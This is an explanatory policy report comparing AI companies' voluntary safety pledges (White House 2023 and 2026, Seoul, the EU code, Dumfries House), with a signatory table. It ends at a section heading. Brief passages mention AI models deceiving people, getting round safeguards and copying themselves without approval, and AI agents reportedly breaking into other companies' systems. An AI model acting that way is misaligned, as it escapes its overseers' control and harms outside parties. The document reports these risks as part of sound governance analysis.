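# Have AI developers beyond the leading labs made comparable safety and ethical commitments?

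## Government declarations, company pledges and what "comparable" means

Since 2023, governments have issued joint declarations on the safety of artificial intelligence (AI), and some AI companies have made public promises about how they will test their systems, protect them from theft and limit the harm they do. The two are easy to confuse, and at a summit in Seoul in May 2024 both appeared on the same day. A declaration states aims that governments share. It places no duty on any company, so a government's signature doesn't mean that the companies in its country have signed up too. A voluntary commitment, or pledge, is a public promise that a company makes about its own conduct although no statute obliges it to.

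Here, "the leading labs" means OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT; Anthropic, which makes Claude; and Google DeepMind, the Google lab that makes Gemini. Their pledges are the reference point for comparison. Whether the many other companies that build AI have promised anything comparable depends a good deal on what we count. A government's signature on a declaration shouldn't count, for reasons that are fairly clear from the earliest declaration.

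### The Bletchley Declaration

In November 2023, twenty-eight countries and the European Union agreed a common text at the UK government's AI safety summit at Bletchley Park. *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (UK government, 2023) lists no companies. The countries listed include the United States, China, the larger European economies, Kenya, Nigeria, Rwanda, Indonesia and the Philippines. New Zealand joined in October 2024.

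Much of the text is general. The governments affirm that AI should be safe, "human-centric, trustworthy and responsible", and list issues that need attention, including human rights, fairness, bias and privacy. They then turn to "frontier" AI, the most capable general-purpose models. (A model is the trained program at the core of a product such as ChatGPT, and a general-purpose one can do many different tasks.) Their main worries about these models are that people might deliberately misuse them, for instance in cyberattacks or biotechnology, or that the models might act in ways their makers did not intend and cannot control. They say the harm could be "serious, even catastrophic".

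In a short passage on developers, the governments say that those who build unusually powerful and potentially harmful systems have "a particularly strong responsibility" for making them safe, including by testing them. The governments also "encourage all relevant actors" to be open about their plans for measuring and reducing dangerous capabilities.

A company that pledges "we will test our models before release" is making a promise about its own conduct, and anyone can later ask whether it kept it. In the Bletchley Declaration, governments express a hope about what developers will do. A developer could ignore that passage without breaking any commitment, since the text contains no deadline for companies, no duty to report and no penalty. The governments also left themselves plenty of discretion, noting that their approaches "may differ based on national circumstances". To turn the hope into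 a duty, a government would have to legislate, as the European Union has done separately with its AI Act.

Declarations can still prompt governments to fund testing institutes, and the summits that produce them give companies an occasion to make pledges. But the declarations themselves are evidence only of what governments have committed to.

### From Seoul to Manchester

At Seoul in May 2024, ten countries and the EU signed a leaders' declaration, and ministers from 27 countries and the EU signed a longer statement about "severe risks", such as models that help someone acquire chemical or biological weapons. China attended but signed neither text, and Brazil and Ireland, which had both joined at Bletchley, were also missing from the signatories. Both texts appear in the Australian government's *The Seoul Declaration by countries attending the AI Seoul Summit* (2024). In their declaration,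 the leaders only "note" the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, which 16 companies made at the same summit.

The Prime Minister of Canada (2025) lists 60 signatories to the Paris statement of February 2025: 58 countries, including China, plus the EU and the African Union Commission. The United Kingdom and the United States did not sign. A British spokesperson said the statement offered too little "practical clarity on global governance", while the Law Gazette reported that the United States declined to give its reasons.

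Both governments rejoined the signatories for the New Delhi Declaration of February 2026. Daily Sabah's *Global summit urges 'secure, trustworthy' AI but offers no binding steps* (2026) reported that 86 countries and two international organisations had endorsed the text, which it said contained no concrete commitments. Vikaspedia's *New Delhi Declaration on AI Impact* (2026) gives a total of 91. About 118 countries took part in the summit, according to Millennium Post's *AI for All* (2026), so about thirty of them had not endorsed the declaration at the first count.

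The next agreement exists only as a proposal. On 30 November 2026 the British prime minister, Andy Burnham, called for a "Manchester Compact" on AI among the G20, the group of the world's largest economies, which the UK will chair in 2027. The Prime Minister's Office's *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026) sets out four "guardrails":

- AI does what people want, and people can tell when it is going wrong and step in.
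- Developers are open about the risks they know of and report incidents quickly.
- Independent experts can check how developers manage those risks.
- AI serves the public good and stays out of the hands of bad actors.

The second and third are more pointed than anything in the Bletchley text about companies. For now, though, companies face only a request. Burnham has asked them to be transparent, and has offered them the help of the AI Security Institute, the British government body that tests advanced models. (The ten principles for developers that a charity, the Ditchley Foundation, published days later after a gathering at Dumfries House in Scotland are a separate matter; the Associated Press reported that the leading labs and Nvidia had representatives at the launch.)

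Burnham hopes G20 leaders will agree the compact in Manchester on 27–28 November 2027, dates given in IBTimes UK's *Andy Burnham Calls for Global AI Safeguards as Risks Near 'Tipping Point'* (2026). Agreement looks hard to reach. President Trump has dismissed the need for international guardrails, according to the Associated Press' *UK's Burnham warns the world is at an AI tipping point* (2026). Few people know what form the compact would take, according to Politico reporting relayed by the Greek outlet Enikos in *«Συμμαχία των Προθύμων» για το AI* ("Coalition of the Willing" for AI). Even if every G20 member signs, the compact may be only another declaration.

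Governments and companies have taken different positions at these summits. China's government did not sign the Seoul ministerial statement, but the 16 companies that made the Seoul commitments came from around the world, including China, according to the UK government's *New commitment to deepen work on severe AI risks*. The United States refused to sign the Paris text, although many of the companies that signed at Seoul had by then complied with their pledge, in Laura Caroli's view in CSIS's *France's AI Action Summit*. She doesn't assess the companies individually, so this is weak evidence of compliance, but it is enough to show that a company's position can't be inferred from its government's.

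### Which developers

The companies outside the leading labs have little in common, and it helps to sort them roughly by what they build.

- Other large developers are big companies that also train advanced models. Meta, Microsoft, Amazon, xAI and Nvidia belong here.
- Smaller model developers train general-purpose models too, with less money or a smaller share of the market. Examples are Mistral in France, Cohere in Canada, Naver in South Korea, G42 in the United Arab Emirates, and Zhipu and MiniMax in China.
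- Application companies build products on models that, for the most part, somebody else trained. A firm that sells a homework tutor or a tool for sorting job applications would be typical.

The line between the leading labs and other developers is not sharp. Microsoft trains its own models and also sells products that run on OpenAI's. Naver is a large company by most standards and is "smaller" only compared with the firms that spend the most on training.

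Sorting companies by what they do matters because the same promise doesn't make sense for all of them. The leading labs promise, for example, to protect their model weights, the numbers a model learns in training, which a thief would need to run it. A company that rents access to another firm's model has no weights to protect, so it shouldn't be marked down for not making this promise. Developers of "open-weight" models publish their weights so that anyone can download and run the models. Theft isn't a concern for these models, but testing before release arguably matters more, because nobody can recall a model once thousands of people have copies.

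It is less clear how much to expect of a smaller developer whose models are good but not the best. The Bletchley Declaration defines frontier models as those that match or exceed "the capabilities present in today's most advanced models", and "today" can be read in two ways. If it means the current date, only a handful of companies ever qualify, and a developer that stays a year behind never does, even though its model can do everything that worried people the year before. If it means November 2023, the threshold is fixed and more companies meet it as the technology spreads. The second reading fits the concern about misuse better, since a model doesn't become less useful to someone planning an attack when a rival releases a stronger one. There is also a case for the first reading, because defences may have improved in the meantime and the strongest models are the most likely to bring surprises.

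### Safety commitments and ethical commitments

"Responsible AI" covers different kinds of promises. A safety commitment, in the narrow sense, concerns severe harm: a model might help someone build a weapon or attack a power grid, it might escape its operators' control, or someone might steal its weights and run it without safeguards. The ministers at Seoul said loss of control might involve models that get round safeguards, deceive people, or copy themselves without human approval. An ethical commitment concerns harms that are already common and usually smaller in any single case. It might cover bias in job or loan decisions, the handling of personal data, what a chatbot may say to a child, labels on AI-generated pictures, or respect for human rights more broadly.

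The Bletchley Declaration discusses ethical and safety commitments in separate paragraphs, one on rights, fairness and privacy and the other on frontier AI. The two still overlap, since the first paragraph mentions deceptive content and the second mentions disinformation, which is nearly the same problem. Either kind of commitment could also reasonably cover a chatbot that encourages a teenager to self-harm.

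Still, the distinction between safety and ethical commitments is useful because the two work differently. In a safety commitment, a company often promises to add stronger protections or hold a model back if tests show that the model has reached a certain dangerous ability (a capability threshold). Michelle Donelan, the British technology secretary at the time of the Seoul summit, described the companies' task there as setting "thresholds of risk beyond which they won't release their models". A developer with a weak model can make such a promise and never have to act on it. Ethical commitments apply even to weak models, since a crude program for screening job applicants can discriminate just as a sophisticated one can. An application company with nothing to report about biological weapons may therefore still have a lot to account for on bias or risks to children.

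People also learn of ethical and safety failures in different ways. Someone rejected by a biased system may notice and complain, though many never find out. A missing safeguard against weapons misuse may draw no complaints until someone tries to misuse the system, so a company's own word is a poor guide and outside review is more valuable. A company can do well on one kind of commitment and have nothing on the other, and an overall verdict on its "responsibility" would hide that.

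### Signed, published, carried out, checked

Even for one kind of commitment, asking whether a company has made it can mean four things: whether the company has signed something, whether it has published what it will do, whether it has done it, and whether anyone outside the company has checked.

Signatures are the easiest to establish, because the organisers of a pledge usually publish a list. They are also cheap. What a company gives up by signing depends on the text, and the text may be vague or may put off the hard part, as when companies at Seoul promised to write safety frameworks later. (A safety framework is a company document that sets out how it will test models for severe risks and what it will do if it finds them.)

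Publication requires more because a company has to think through which tests it will run, what results would worry it and who can stop a release before it can write them down. The written plan also gives outsiders something to hold the company to. A page of principles does neither, since a statement like "We take safety seriously" is compatible with any conduct.

It is much harder to know whether a company has carried out its plan. The evidence might be test results, a delayed product, or a record of who approved a release and why. Most of this stays inside the company, and what becomes public is usually what the company chose to publish. If a developer publishes nothing, outsiders can't easily tell whether it tested thoroughly or not at all.

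The last question is therefore about external evaluation, which means testing or auditing by someone outside the company. An evaluator who picks the tests, has enough time with the model and is free to publish the results provides a better check than a consultant whom the company pays to review a summary. Governments have gradually turned their attention to external evaluation. At Bletchley they encouraged openness about plans. The Seoul ministers recognised a growing role for themselves in "promoting credible external evaluations", and the third of Burnham's guardrails is almost entirely about it.

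The four questions don't quite build on one another, so the answer to one doesn't settle the others. A company can test its models carefully without signing any commitments. Outsiders can test an open-weight model without asking its developer. This tells them a lot about the model but less about how the company decides what to release.

Larkmoor is an invented company with 200 staff that trains a general-purpose model. At a summit, its chief executive signs a pledge to publish a safety framework within nine months, test its models for help with biological weapons before each release, and let outside experts examine the results. The organisers add Larkmoor to their list of signatories. Nine months later, its website has a page headed "Our values" that includes no tests or thresholds. The engineers mean to run the weapons tests, but a competitor announces a launch date, and Larkmoor releases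 its next model without them, after two days of checking for offensive language. A government institute emails to offer an evaluation, but the legal department doesn't reply. Nobody at Larkmoor has lied, and the model is quite possibly harmless, but nobody knows, including Larkmoor. The organisers' list doesn't distinguish Larkmoor from a company that kept all its promises.

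## Who signed the American and international pledges

Governments have persuaded AI companies to sign pledges three times since 2023: at the White House in 2023, at the Seoul summit in 2024, and at the White House again in September 2026. A fourth text, the Dumfries House Principles of December 2026, came out of talks that King Charles convened, and reports conflict on whether any company signed it. The four texts contain quite different commitments, so counting signatures is of little use without knowing what each text requires.

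### The White House commitments of 2023

On 21 July 2023 the White House announced that Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI had agreed to eight commitments. A law firm's summary, Davis Wright Tremaine's *White House Announces Voluntary AI Governance Commitments from Seven Leading Companies*, sets them out. The companies said they would:

- attack their own models to find weaknesses ("red-teaming"), with the help of outsiders, looking at misuse, risks to society and dangers such as biological and cyber attacks;
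- set up a way to share information about dangerous capabilities and attempts to get round safeguards;
- protect unreleased model weights against thieves, including thieves on the staff;
- reward outsiders who find and report flaws;
- help people tell whether sound or images came from AI, for instance with a watermark;
- publish a report on each significant new model, covering its abilities, its limits and the uses it suits;
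- give priority to research on societal risks such as bias, discrimination and loss of privacy;
- build AI that helps with problems such as climate change and cancer.

This list mixes safety commitments with ethical ones, and some are much firmer than others. The commitment on model weights is fairly concrete: companies give access only to staff whose jobs require it and run a programme to detect insider threats. The commitment on society's great problems is so loose that any AI company would find it hard to break.

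None of the eight commits a company to withholding a model. If red-teaming showed that a new model gave real help to someone building a weapon, the company would have to give the public some account of its tests, as far as it responsibly could, but it could then release the model without breaking its word.

The commitments were also narrow. Where they mention particular models, they apply only to generative models "overall more powerful than the current industry frontier". The text names GPT-4, Claude 2, PaLM 2, Titan and, for images, DALL-E 2 among the models that a new one would have to surpass. The commitments therefore did not require the seven companies to test or report on anything they were already selling when they signed. They would cover the next major model from a company near the frontier, but might cover nothing from a company well behind it for years.

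That became a practical problem two months later, when eight more companies joined. McKay lists them in *Eight More AI Companies Commit to Voluntary National AI Safety Efforts* as Adobe, Cohere, IBM, Nvidia, Palantir, Salesforce, Scale AI and Stability AI. Most of them weren't competing to build the world's strongest model, and for this round the White House changed the promises about particular models to cover any generative model more powerful than the signatory's own current best. Apple joined in July 2024, bringing the total to sixteen.

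The new wording matters for smaller developers. Suppose Cohere trains a language model that clearly improves on its last one but still trails GPT-4. The July wording would not commit Cohere to red-teaming the model or reporting on it publicly. The September wording would commit it to both, because it compares the model with Cohere's own earlier work. But those promises never apply to a company that keeps releasing models at about the same level or builds on models from elsewhere. Salesforce and Palantir, which mainly sell software, could probably honour much of the list without changing what they do.

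According to McKay, the White House presented the commitments as a temporary measure until regulation. The July text says they last until regulations "covering substantially the same issues" take effect. It contains no means of enforcement, although a company that breaks a public promise may violate consumer protection law.

### The Seoul commitments

At the Seoul summit in May 2024, companies promised for the first time in this series not to build or release a model under some conditions. *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), in the policy database AGORA, reproduces the text and the first sixteen names. Nine of the sixteen are American: Amazon, Anthropic, Google, IBM, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI and xAI. The others are Cohere, Mistral, Naver, Samsung Electronics, Zhipu, and two organisations from the United Arab Emirates, G42 and the Technology Innovation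 Institute.

The text groups its promises under three "outcomes". The first is that companies manage the risks of their frontier models effectively, and it holds most of the substance. A signatory undertakes to:

1. assess the risks of a model before deploying it and, "as appropriate", before and during training;
2. set thresholds at which a severe risk would be intolerable unless the company reduced it, and check whether a model has crossed a threshold or is getting close;
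3. explain which safeguards will keep the risk within those thresholds, including security for unreleased weights;
4. say in advance what it will do if a model reaches a threshold, and continue only if the remaining risk stays below it;
5. keep investing in its ability to do all this.

In the fourth step, the companies commit "not to develop or deploy a model or system at all" if no safeguard can bring the risk below the threshold. The second outcome is internal accountability, which means giving people defined responsibilities and enough resources to achieve the first outcome. The third is openness, which means reporting publicly on how they are implementing the commitments, except where publication would increase risk or reveal commercial secrets out of proportion to the public benefit. Companies also share more detail with trusted bodies such as their home governments.

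The value of the promise to hold back depends on the thresholds, which each company sets for itself. For example, two developers with equally capable models could set different thresholds, the first at a model that can walk a novice through making a known pathogen and the second at a model that can design a new one. If tests show that both models can do the former but not the latter, and safeguards don't work, the first company has promised to keep its model back, but the second can release its model and still comply with the Seoul text. To limit this problem, the text asks companies to explain how they chose their thresholds, give specific examples of intolerable situations, and take input from trusted actors, including governments where appropriate. It also says that it should be possible to assess whether a model has breached a threshold. These requests are reasonable, but nobody has the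 job of rejecting a threshold that is too lax.

The commitments on external evaluation are weaker. Companies should consider the results of outside tests "as appropriate", and they must explain "how, if at all" outsiders take part in assessing their risks, so a company that involved no outsiders could satisfy the second clause by saying so.

The commitments cover only frontier models, which the text defines as highly capable general-purpose models that "match or exceed the capabilities present in the most advanced models". The natural reading is that this threshold rises each time somebody releases a stronger model, whereas the Bletchley definition allowed for a fixed one. If so, some of the smaller signatories may have promised to handle frontier models carefully without having any. They may have signed because they meant the promises to guide their work, which would be to their credit,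 but the wording still makes it easy for them to say the commitments don't apply to them.

In the Seoul text, the companies affirm a list of "current best practices" before the three outcomes. The list follows the eight White House commitments of 2023 item by item, in the same order, from red-teaming to helping address the world's greatest challenges. It gives less detail and omits watermarks, for example. Mistral, Naver, Zhipu and the other Seoul signatories that never signed the White House commitments still accepted something close to the American list, so looking only at the White House signatories would underestimate what these firms have promised.

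Four more companies joined on 7 February 2025, when the UK government updated its official list. MLex (2025) named them as Nvidia, the American start-up Magic, and the Chinese developers MiniMax and 01.ai. They brought the number of signatories to twenty and the number of Chinese signatories from one to three. The Seoul text required each company to publish a safety framework by the Paris summit, which took place the following week. *Frontier AI Safety Policies*, an undated list kept by the AI evaluation group METR, includes frameworks from Nvidia and Magic but none from MiniMax or 01.ai.

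### The White House accord of September 2026

President Trump signed the second White House pledge, the one-page "White House Accord on Super Intelligence", on 29 September 2026 together with Sundar Pichai of Google, Dario Amodei of Anthropic, Greg Brockman of OpenAI, Mark Zuckerberg of Meta, Elon Musk of xAI and Jensen Huang of Nvidia. "Super intelligence" here is another name for artificial intelligence. Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his ‘super intelligence’ accord* reported that Trump told US government agencies the same day to use the new term in place of "artificial intelligence" in official communications.

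The accord asks each company for four layers of "controls and audits", which Republic World's *‘Morally Binding’ But Voluntary* quotes at length:

1. Internal controls monitor what a model can do and whether it behaves as its developers intend, during training and after deployment. They cover cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical threats, and they should ensure that models "do not hack or access technical systems in unintended ways".
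2. An internal team checks that these controls work and that the company fixes any problems.
3. An independent external auditor or evaluator assesses whether the controls are operating as intended.
4. An independent committee of the board of directors oversees the arrangement and receives reports from the internal teams and the outside auditor.

The clause about hacking was topical because OpenAI and Anthropic had both disclosed that their AI agents (models that carry out tasks by themselves) had broken into other companies' systems.

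Signatories of the accord promise to bring in an outside auditor, whereas Seoul signatories only promise to explain whether outsiders are involved. But the auditor only assesses whether the controls work "as intended", and the company decides what it intends. If a developer's only safeguard against biological misuse is a filter that blocks a short list of words, an auditor could truthfully report that the filter blocks every word on the list. The accord also doesn't appoint a common auditor or set a single testing method, as Business Standard's *US AI accord* points out, although the companies agreed to meet regularly to work out standards.

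Unlike the Seoul commitments, the four layers also set no thresholds, include no promise to withhold a dangerous model, and don't require a company to publish anything. The accord refers instead to remedying issues that the checks find. The auditor's findings go to the board committee, so the public may learn that an audit took place without learning the result. These omissions matter less for a company that signed both texts, as every signatory of the accord has, because its Seoul promises still stand.

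Trump called the accord "morally binding". It has no legal force, though the signatories say in it that turning its steps into law may make sense over time.

According to Hindustan Times, Satya Nadella of Microsoft, Jeff Bezos of Amazon, Lisa Su of AMD, and Alex Karp and Shyam Sankar of Palantir attended the White House meeting but didn't sign. The accord is for companies that train and deploy frontier models, which may explain why AMD, whose main business is chips, and Palantir, which builds software around models, aren't on it. That doesn't explain why Microsoft and Amazon are missing, since both train their own models and both signed earlier pledges in 2023 and 2024. Neither the accord nor the reporting gives a reason, so they may not have refused, but two of the largest companies in the industry haven't promised to hire an outside auditor under this scheme.

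The signatories seem not to have grown in number since. On 3 December 2026 Trump's AI task force met the companies that had signed, and CNA lists the same six, with SpaceX in the place of xAI (both are Musk's companies). They settled some dates:

| Date | What the companies agreed |
|---|---|
| 31 December 2026 | Form the internal team and hire the external auditor |
| 31 December 2026 | Announce a process for putting internal controls in place |
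| 31 January 2027 | Have minimum internal standards for those controls |
| 31 January 2027 | "Aim to have" the board committee meet to review compliance |

The dates improve on the September text, because anyone can check on 1 January whether a company has named an auditor. But one December item is only an announcement about a process, and the board meeting is only an aim. An auditor hired on the last permitted day would have had a month at the company before the committee met, which isn't long to examine how a frontier developer monitors its models. LaCasse's *UK secures latest AI safety pledges from major frontier model developers* calls the deadlines binding, citing the news site Semafor. That looks too strong, since the article adds that nobody knows what would happen to a company that missed them.

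### The Dumfries House Principles

The day after that meeting, the Ditchley Foundation published the ten Dumfries House Principles, which grew out of confidential talks that followed the King's gathering of AI leaders in Scotland in September. *King Charles’s AI summit produces 10 principles for human-centred AI* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the document describes AI as an essential engine of human progress that must serve people and the environment. It calls caution at the frontier common sense. It also says that power over the technology should be accountable, and that humans must stay accountable where the stakes are highest, in both the physical and digital worlds. Under the principles, AI should be safe, honest and transparent by design, its benefits and burdens should fall fairly, and it should lead to more fulfilling work and wider access to education.

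Few people would object to these principles, but they are hard to use as a standard because no test could show that a company had failed to treat caution as common sense. The foundation's stated aim is to offer values and limits for judging choices, and it says the principles don't prescribe a system of regulation. Some passages are more specific. The Associated Press reported that the text tells developers to address unintended consequences, including "potential existential risks". Another passage, quoted in The National's *King Charles leads push against 'misuse' of AI technology* (2026), says that "developers and deployers should share a proportionate responsibility for foreseeable harms". Deployers are companies that put a model to use, so this passage covers the application companies that the Seoul text and the accord mostly leave out, though it doesn't say what share of the responsibility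 is proportionate.

Reports disagree about whether the companies signed the principles, agreed to them or helped write them. LaCasse, relying on the BBC, calls Anthropic, OpenAI, Nvidia, Google and Microsoft "signatories". LBC's *King warns ‘little time to lose’ to protect humanity from AI threats* says leading firms agreed to the principles. Other accounts are more cautious. Constantin writes that people from Google DeepMind, Nvidia, OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and Amazon were among those who worked on the text, and Khaleej Times' *King Charles and tech giants set out principles for human-centred AI* (2026) says that Ditchley developed it "with" companies. IT-Online's (2026) detailed account of the launch quotes the foundation's director and an OpenAI executive but mentions no signatories. Faisal's *King Charles Unveils 10 AI Rules Agreed With Google, Nvidia and OpenAI* (2026) says explicitly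 that the principles carry no list of signatories, though the article appeared in a little-known outlet.

The companies probably took part without formally signing. Organisers who have signatures usually publish them, as the British government did after Seoul, and none of these accounts reproduces a list. A reporter could also easily write "agreed" or "signed" when executives praise a document at Buckingham Palace. The distinction makes some practical difference, because an employee who helps to draft a text has not bound the employer to it, and a company that later behaved badly could fairly say that it had promised nothing at Dumfries House.

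### Firms against pledges

The table below covers every company that signed at least one of the three pledges. The last column gives each company's reported part in the Dumfries House talks. The table leaves out anything companies may have pledged at the New Delhi summit of February 2026. A dash means the company doesn't appear.

| Company | White House commitments | Seoul commitments | White House accord, 2026 | Dumfries House Principles |
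|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | July 2023 | May 2024 | Signed | Took part |
| Google (with Google DeepMind) | July 2023 | May 2024 | Signed | Took part |
| OpenAI | July 2023 | May 2024 | Signed | Took part |
| Nvidia | September 2023 | February 2025 | Signed | Took part |
| Meta | July 2023 | May 2024 | Signed | – |
| Amazon | July 2023 | May 2024 | Attended, did not sign | Took part |
| Microsoft | July 2023 | May 2024 | Attended, did not sign | Took part |
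| xAI | – | May 2024 | Signed | – |
| Cohere | September 2023 | May 2024 | – | – |
| IBM | September 2023 | May 2024 | – | – |
| Inflection | July 2023 | May 2024 | – | – |
| G42 | – | May 2024 | – | – |
| Mistral | – | May 2024 | – | – |
| Naver | – | May 2024 | – | – |
| Samsung Electronics | – | May 2024 | – | – |
| Technology Innovation Institute | – | May 2024 | – | – |
| Zhipu | – | May 2024 | – | – |
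| 01.ai | – | February 2025 | – | – |
| Magic | – | February 2025 | – | – |
| MiniMax | – | February 2025 | – | – |
| Adobe | September 2023 | – | – | – |
| Palantir | September 2023 | – | Attended, did not sign | – |
| Salesforce | September 2023 | – | – | – |
| Scale AI | September 2023 | – | – | – |
| Stability AI | September 2023 | – | – | – |
| Apple | July 2024 | – | – | – |

Sixteen, twenty and six signatures make 42, but they come from only 26 companies. Five of these signed all three pledges: the leading labs, Meta and Nvidia. Fifteen signed just one. So if we ask whether developers beyond the leading labs have signed comparable pledges, the answer for a handful of very large American companies is yes, and in Nvidia's case the record matches that of the leading labs column for column. (It got there later, though, joining the Seoul commitments nine months after the others.)

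A single list of signatories is a poor guide to a company's commitments. Microsoft and Amazon have not signed the accord, but through the Seoul commitments both have promised to set thresholds and to hold back a model that they can't make safe, which is more demanding than anything in the accord. They have not made the accord's commitment to an outside auditor and a board committee. xAI did not join the White House commitments of 2023, but it has signed the two later texts, which are more demanding.

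The smaller model developers' pledges come almost entirely from Seoul, where companies signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments. Nine companies signed only that pledge, and eight of them are from outside the United States. Their absence from the two American pledges means little, since the White House had no particular reason to invite a company from Abu Dhabi or Seongnam. But Mistral, Naver and MiniMax each have only one signature in this table, on a text whose definition of frontier AI may not cover their models. Meta has committed to considerably more, although all four companies signed the Seoul pledge.

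DeepSeek, Alibaba, Moonshot AI, ByteDance, Tencent and Baidu signed none of these pledges. DeepSeek and Alibaba are the most conspicuous omissions because people worldwide download and run their open-weight models. China and the EU have their own schemes, so a company missing here may have made commitments elsewhere. Among American companies, the image generator Midjourney, the search company Perplexity and Character.AI, whose chatbots play invented characters, also signed none. Signing would have required little of them, since most of these pledges concern training and releasing the most capable general-purpose models. The pledges cover very little about what a chatbot says to a fifteen-year-old, which is the main risk for some companies.

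## Who joined the schemes of the EU, China and other countries

DeepSeek, Alibaba, Tencent, Baidu and ByteDance signed none of the American or summit pledges, but all five signed a set of safety commitments in China in December 2024 (ByteDance through its cloud business, Volcano Engine). In Europe, Germany's Aleph Alpha and a dozen other companies missing from the earlier lists have signed an EU code of practice. The companies' promises vary widely, from deciding before release whether a model is too dangerous to sell to labeling pictures or answering a questionnaire.

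### The EU's code for general-purpose models

Independent experts wrote the EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, and the European Commission published it on 10 July 2025. The EU's AI Act already places legal duties on companies that offer general-purpose models in the EU, and the code gives them one way to show that they comply. Signing is voluntary, but companies that don't sign must still obey the Act. Staying out of the code therefore matters less than staying out of the Seoul commitments, which were not backed by any law.

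According to the European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, two of the code's three chapters, on transparency and copyright, are for every developer of a general-purpose model. The third, on safety and security, is relevant only to "the small number of providers of the most advanced models".

Under the transparency chapter, a developer keeps its model's documentation up to date, gives relevant parts of it to companies that build products on the model, and shows it to the Commission's AI Office on request. The copyright chapter covers training data and outputs. UGGC Avocats' *AI Act* (2025), a law firm's guide, lists the chapter's main measures: signatories use protected material only if they may lawfully copy it, respect rights holders' opt-outs, try to stop the model from producing infringing content, and give people a way to complain.

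The safety and security chapter is the one to compare with Seoul. Its ten commitments, which appear in the Future of Life Institute's *Code of Practice Explorer*, come to roughly this. A signatory:

- writes a safety framework, puts it into practice, updates it and notifies the AI Office of it;
- identifies the large-scale ("systemic") risks from its model and develops scenarios for each one;
- analyses those risks, partly by testing the model and partly by monitoring it after release;
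- sets criteria for acceptable risk, and uses them to decide whether to go on developing, selling or using the model;
- adds safeguards, and protects the model against theft;
- sends the AI Office a report on the model before putting it on the market;
- gives named people responsibility for these risks, with enough resources;
- tracks serious incidents and reports them to the authorities without undue delay;
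- keeps records, and publishes summaries of the framework and model reports "as necessary".

Much of this also appears in the Seoul commitments, including the promise to decide whether to proceed with a model based on its level of risk. Each company still sets its own criteria, but under the code the AI Office receives the framework and the model report and can ask questions about both. The promise to report incidents is also firmer than anything in the Seoul outcomes. The code is arguably less open to the public, who may get only a summary of the documents the regulator receives in full.

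Smaller developers may put less detail in their model reports. A signatory also doesn't have to protect a model against theft if someone else has already published a more capable one for anyone to download. This exemption is sensible because a thief could download the more capable model instead.

Signing has some practical advantages. The European Commission's *General FAQ* says the AI Office will focus on whether signatories follow the code. Companies that don't sign have to show compliance another way, such as by analysing the gaps between their own measures and the code's, and can expect more requests for information and for access to their models. Signatories can leave out a chapter, but they then lose the code's benefits for the duties that chapter covers. They can also withdraw from the code at any time. In the early months, the AI Office wouldn't necessarily treat a signatory that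 hadn't implemented everything as having broken its commitments.

### Who signed the code and who stayed out

On 1 August 2025 the European Commission announced the first 26 signatories of its AI code, including Amazon, Google, Microsoft, IBM, OpenAI, Mistral and Aleph Alpha (Kroet, *Some 26 tech companies sign up to EU Commission's AI Code*). In April 2026 the Commission listed 28 companies, plus xAI for one chapter. By September it listed 21, again plus xAI. Eight small firms, among them Accexible, Lawise and Virtuo Turing, had left the list, and AI Studio Delta had joined. None of the well-known developers had left. The Commission does not give reasons on its list. The eight firms may have withdrawn, closed, or found that they didn't train models of their own and had no use for the code.

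Eight of the 21 had also signed at Seoul: the leading labs (Google signed for DeepMind), Amazon, Microsoft, IBM, Cohere and Mistral. The other 13 had signed none of the American or summit pledges. Most are small European developers, such as Aleph Alpha, the French firms LINAGORA and Pleias, and Black Forest Labs, a German company that makes image generators. The 13 also include Fastweb, an Italian telecoms company, and two American sellers of business software, ServiceNow and WRITER.

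It is hard to tell how much these 13 have promised on safety, because the Commission doesn't indicate which signatories have a model advanced enough for the safety chapter to apply. A company without such a model can still sign the chapter and should then name the models it will apply the chapter to, but the public list doesn't show whether any company has done so. For a firm like Fastweb, the code is probably a promise about documentation and copyright, which is worth having but isn't comparable to a promise to hold back a dangerous model.

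Meta refused to sign the EU's AI Code of Practice. In July 2025 its head of global affairs, Joel Kaplan, wrote that the code created legal uncertainties for developers and included "measures which go far beyond the scope of the AI Act" (Bloomberg Law, *Meta Says It Won’t Sign EU’s AI Code, Calling It Overreach*, 2025). He also argued that it could slow AI in Europe and hurt European companies (The Decoder, *Meta refuses to sign EU's AI Code of Practice, citing legal uncertainty*).

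Meta's reasons have some merit. Google's president of global affairs, Kent Walker, shared the worry that the Act and the code would slow AI in Europe, but Google signed anyway. Legal uncertainty is also a fair complaint about a new text that a regulator will interpret as it goes along. But the objection is less persuasive because Meta could have signed only part of the code. MLex's *Meta won't sign EU AI Act code of practice* (2025) notes that the Commission had already said companies could opt out of individual chapters. Meta could have signed the safety chapter, which resembles what it promised at Seoul, and left the rest. It may have objected more to a regulator's involvement than to the promises themselves, though that isn't clear from Kaplan's statement. Even without signing, Meta has the same legal duties as everyone else.

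xAI did use the option. It signed only the safety and security chapter, so it has to show in other ways that it meets the rules on transparency and copyright. On severe risks, xAI has therefore made the same promise to the EU as OpenAI and Anthropic have. On what it trains its models with and how it documents them, it has promised less than Pleias. A single mark for "signed the EU code" would misdescribe the company either way.

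No large Chinese developer is on the list. DeepSeek, Alibaba, Tencent and Baidu are missing, as are Zhipu, which signed the Seoul commitments at the summit, and MiniMax and 01.ai, which joined them in February 2025. Naver, Samsung and G42, which also signed at the summit, and Nvidia, which joined later, are absent too. Some of these companies may sell little in Europe, so their absence is weaker evidence than Meta's public and deliberate refusal.

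The AI Office can also investigate companies that haven't joined. On 29 August 2026 it sent its first formal requests for information under the Act, according to Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* (2026). One set asked developers about the safety and security of their models, including independent external evaluation. Another went to more than 30 companies that had published no detailed summary of their training data and had not joined informal talks with the office. Arab 48's article on the enforcement of the Act, *قانون الذكاء الاصطناعي الأوروبي يدخل اختبار الإنفاذ العملي* (2026), reports that the recipients included Chinese companies. The Commission hasn't named the companies, and a request doesn't mean that it has found a breach. Still, by demanding answers about external evaluation, the office is already doing more checking than anyone did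 under the Seoul text.

OpenAI, Google, Microsoft and others joined the AI Office's task force for signatories to work on guidance and technical questions. It first met in January 2026, as Bertuzzi reported in *AI model developers see EU launch task force* (2026).

### The EU's code on labelling

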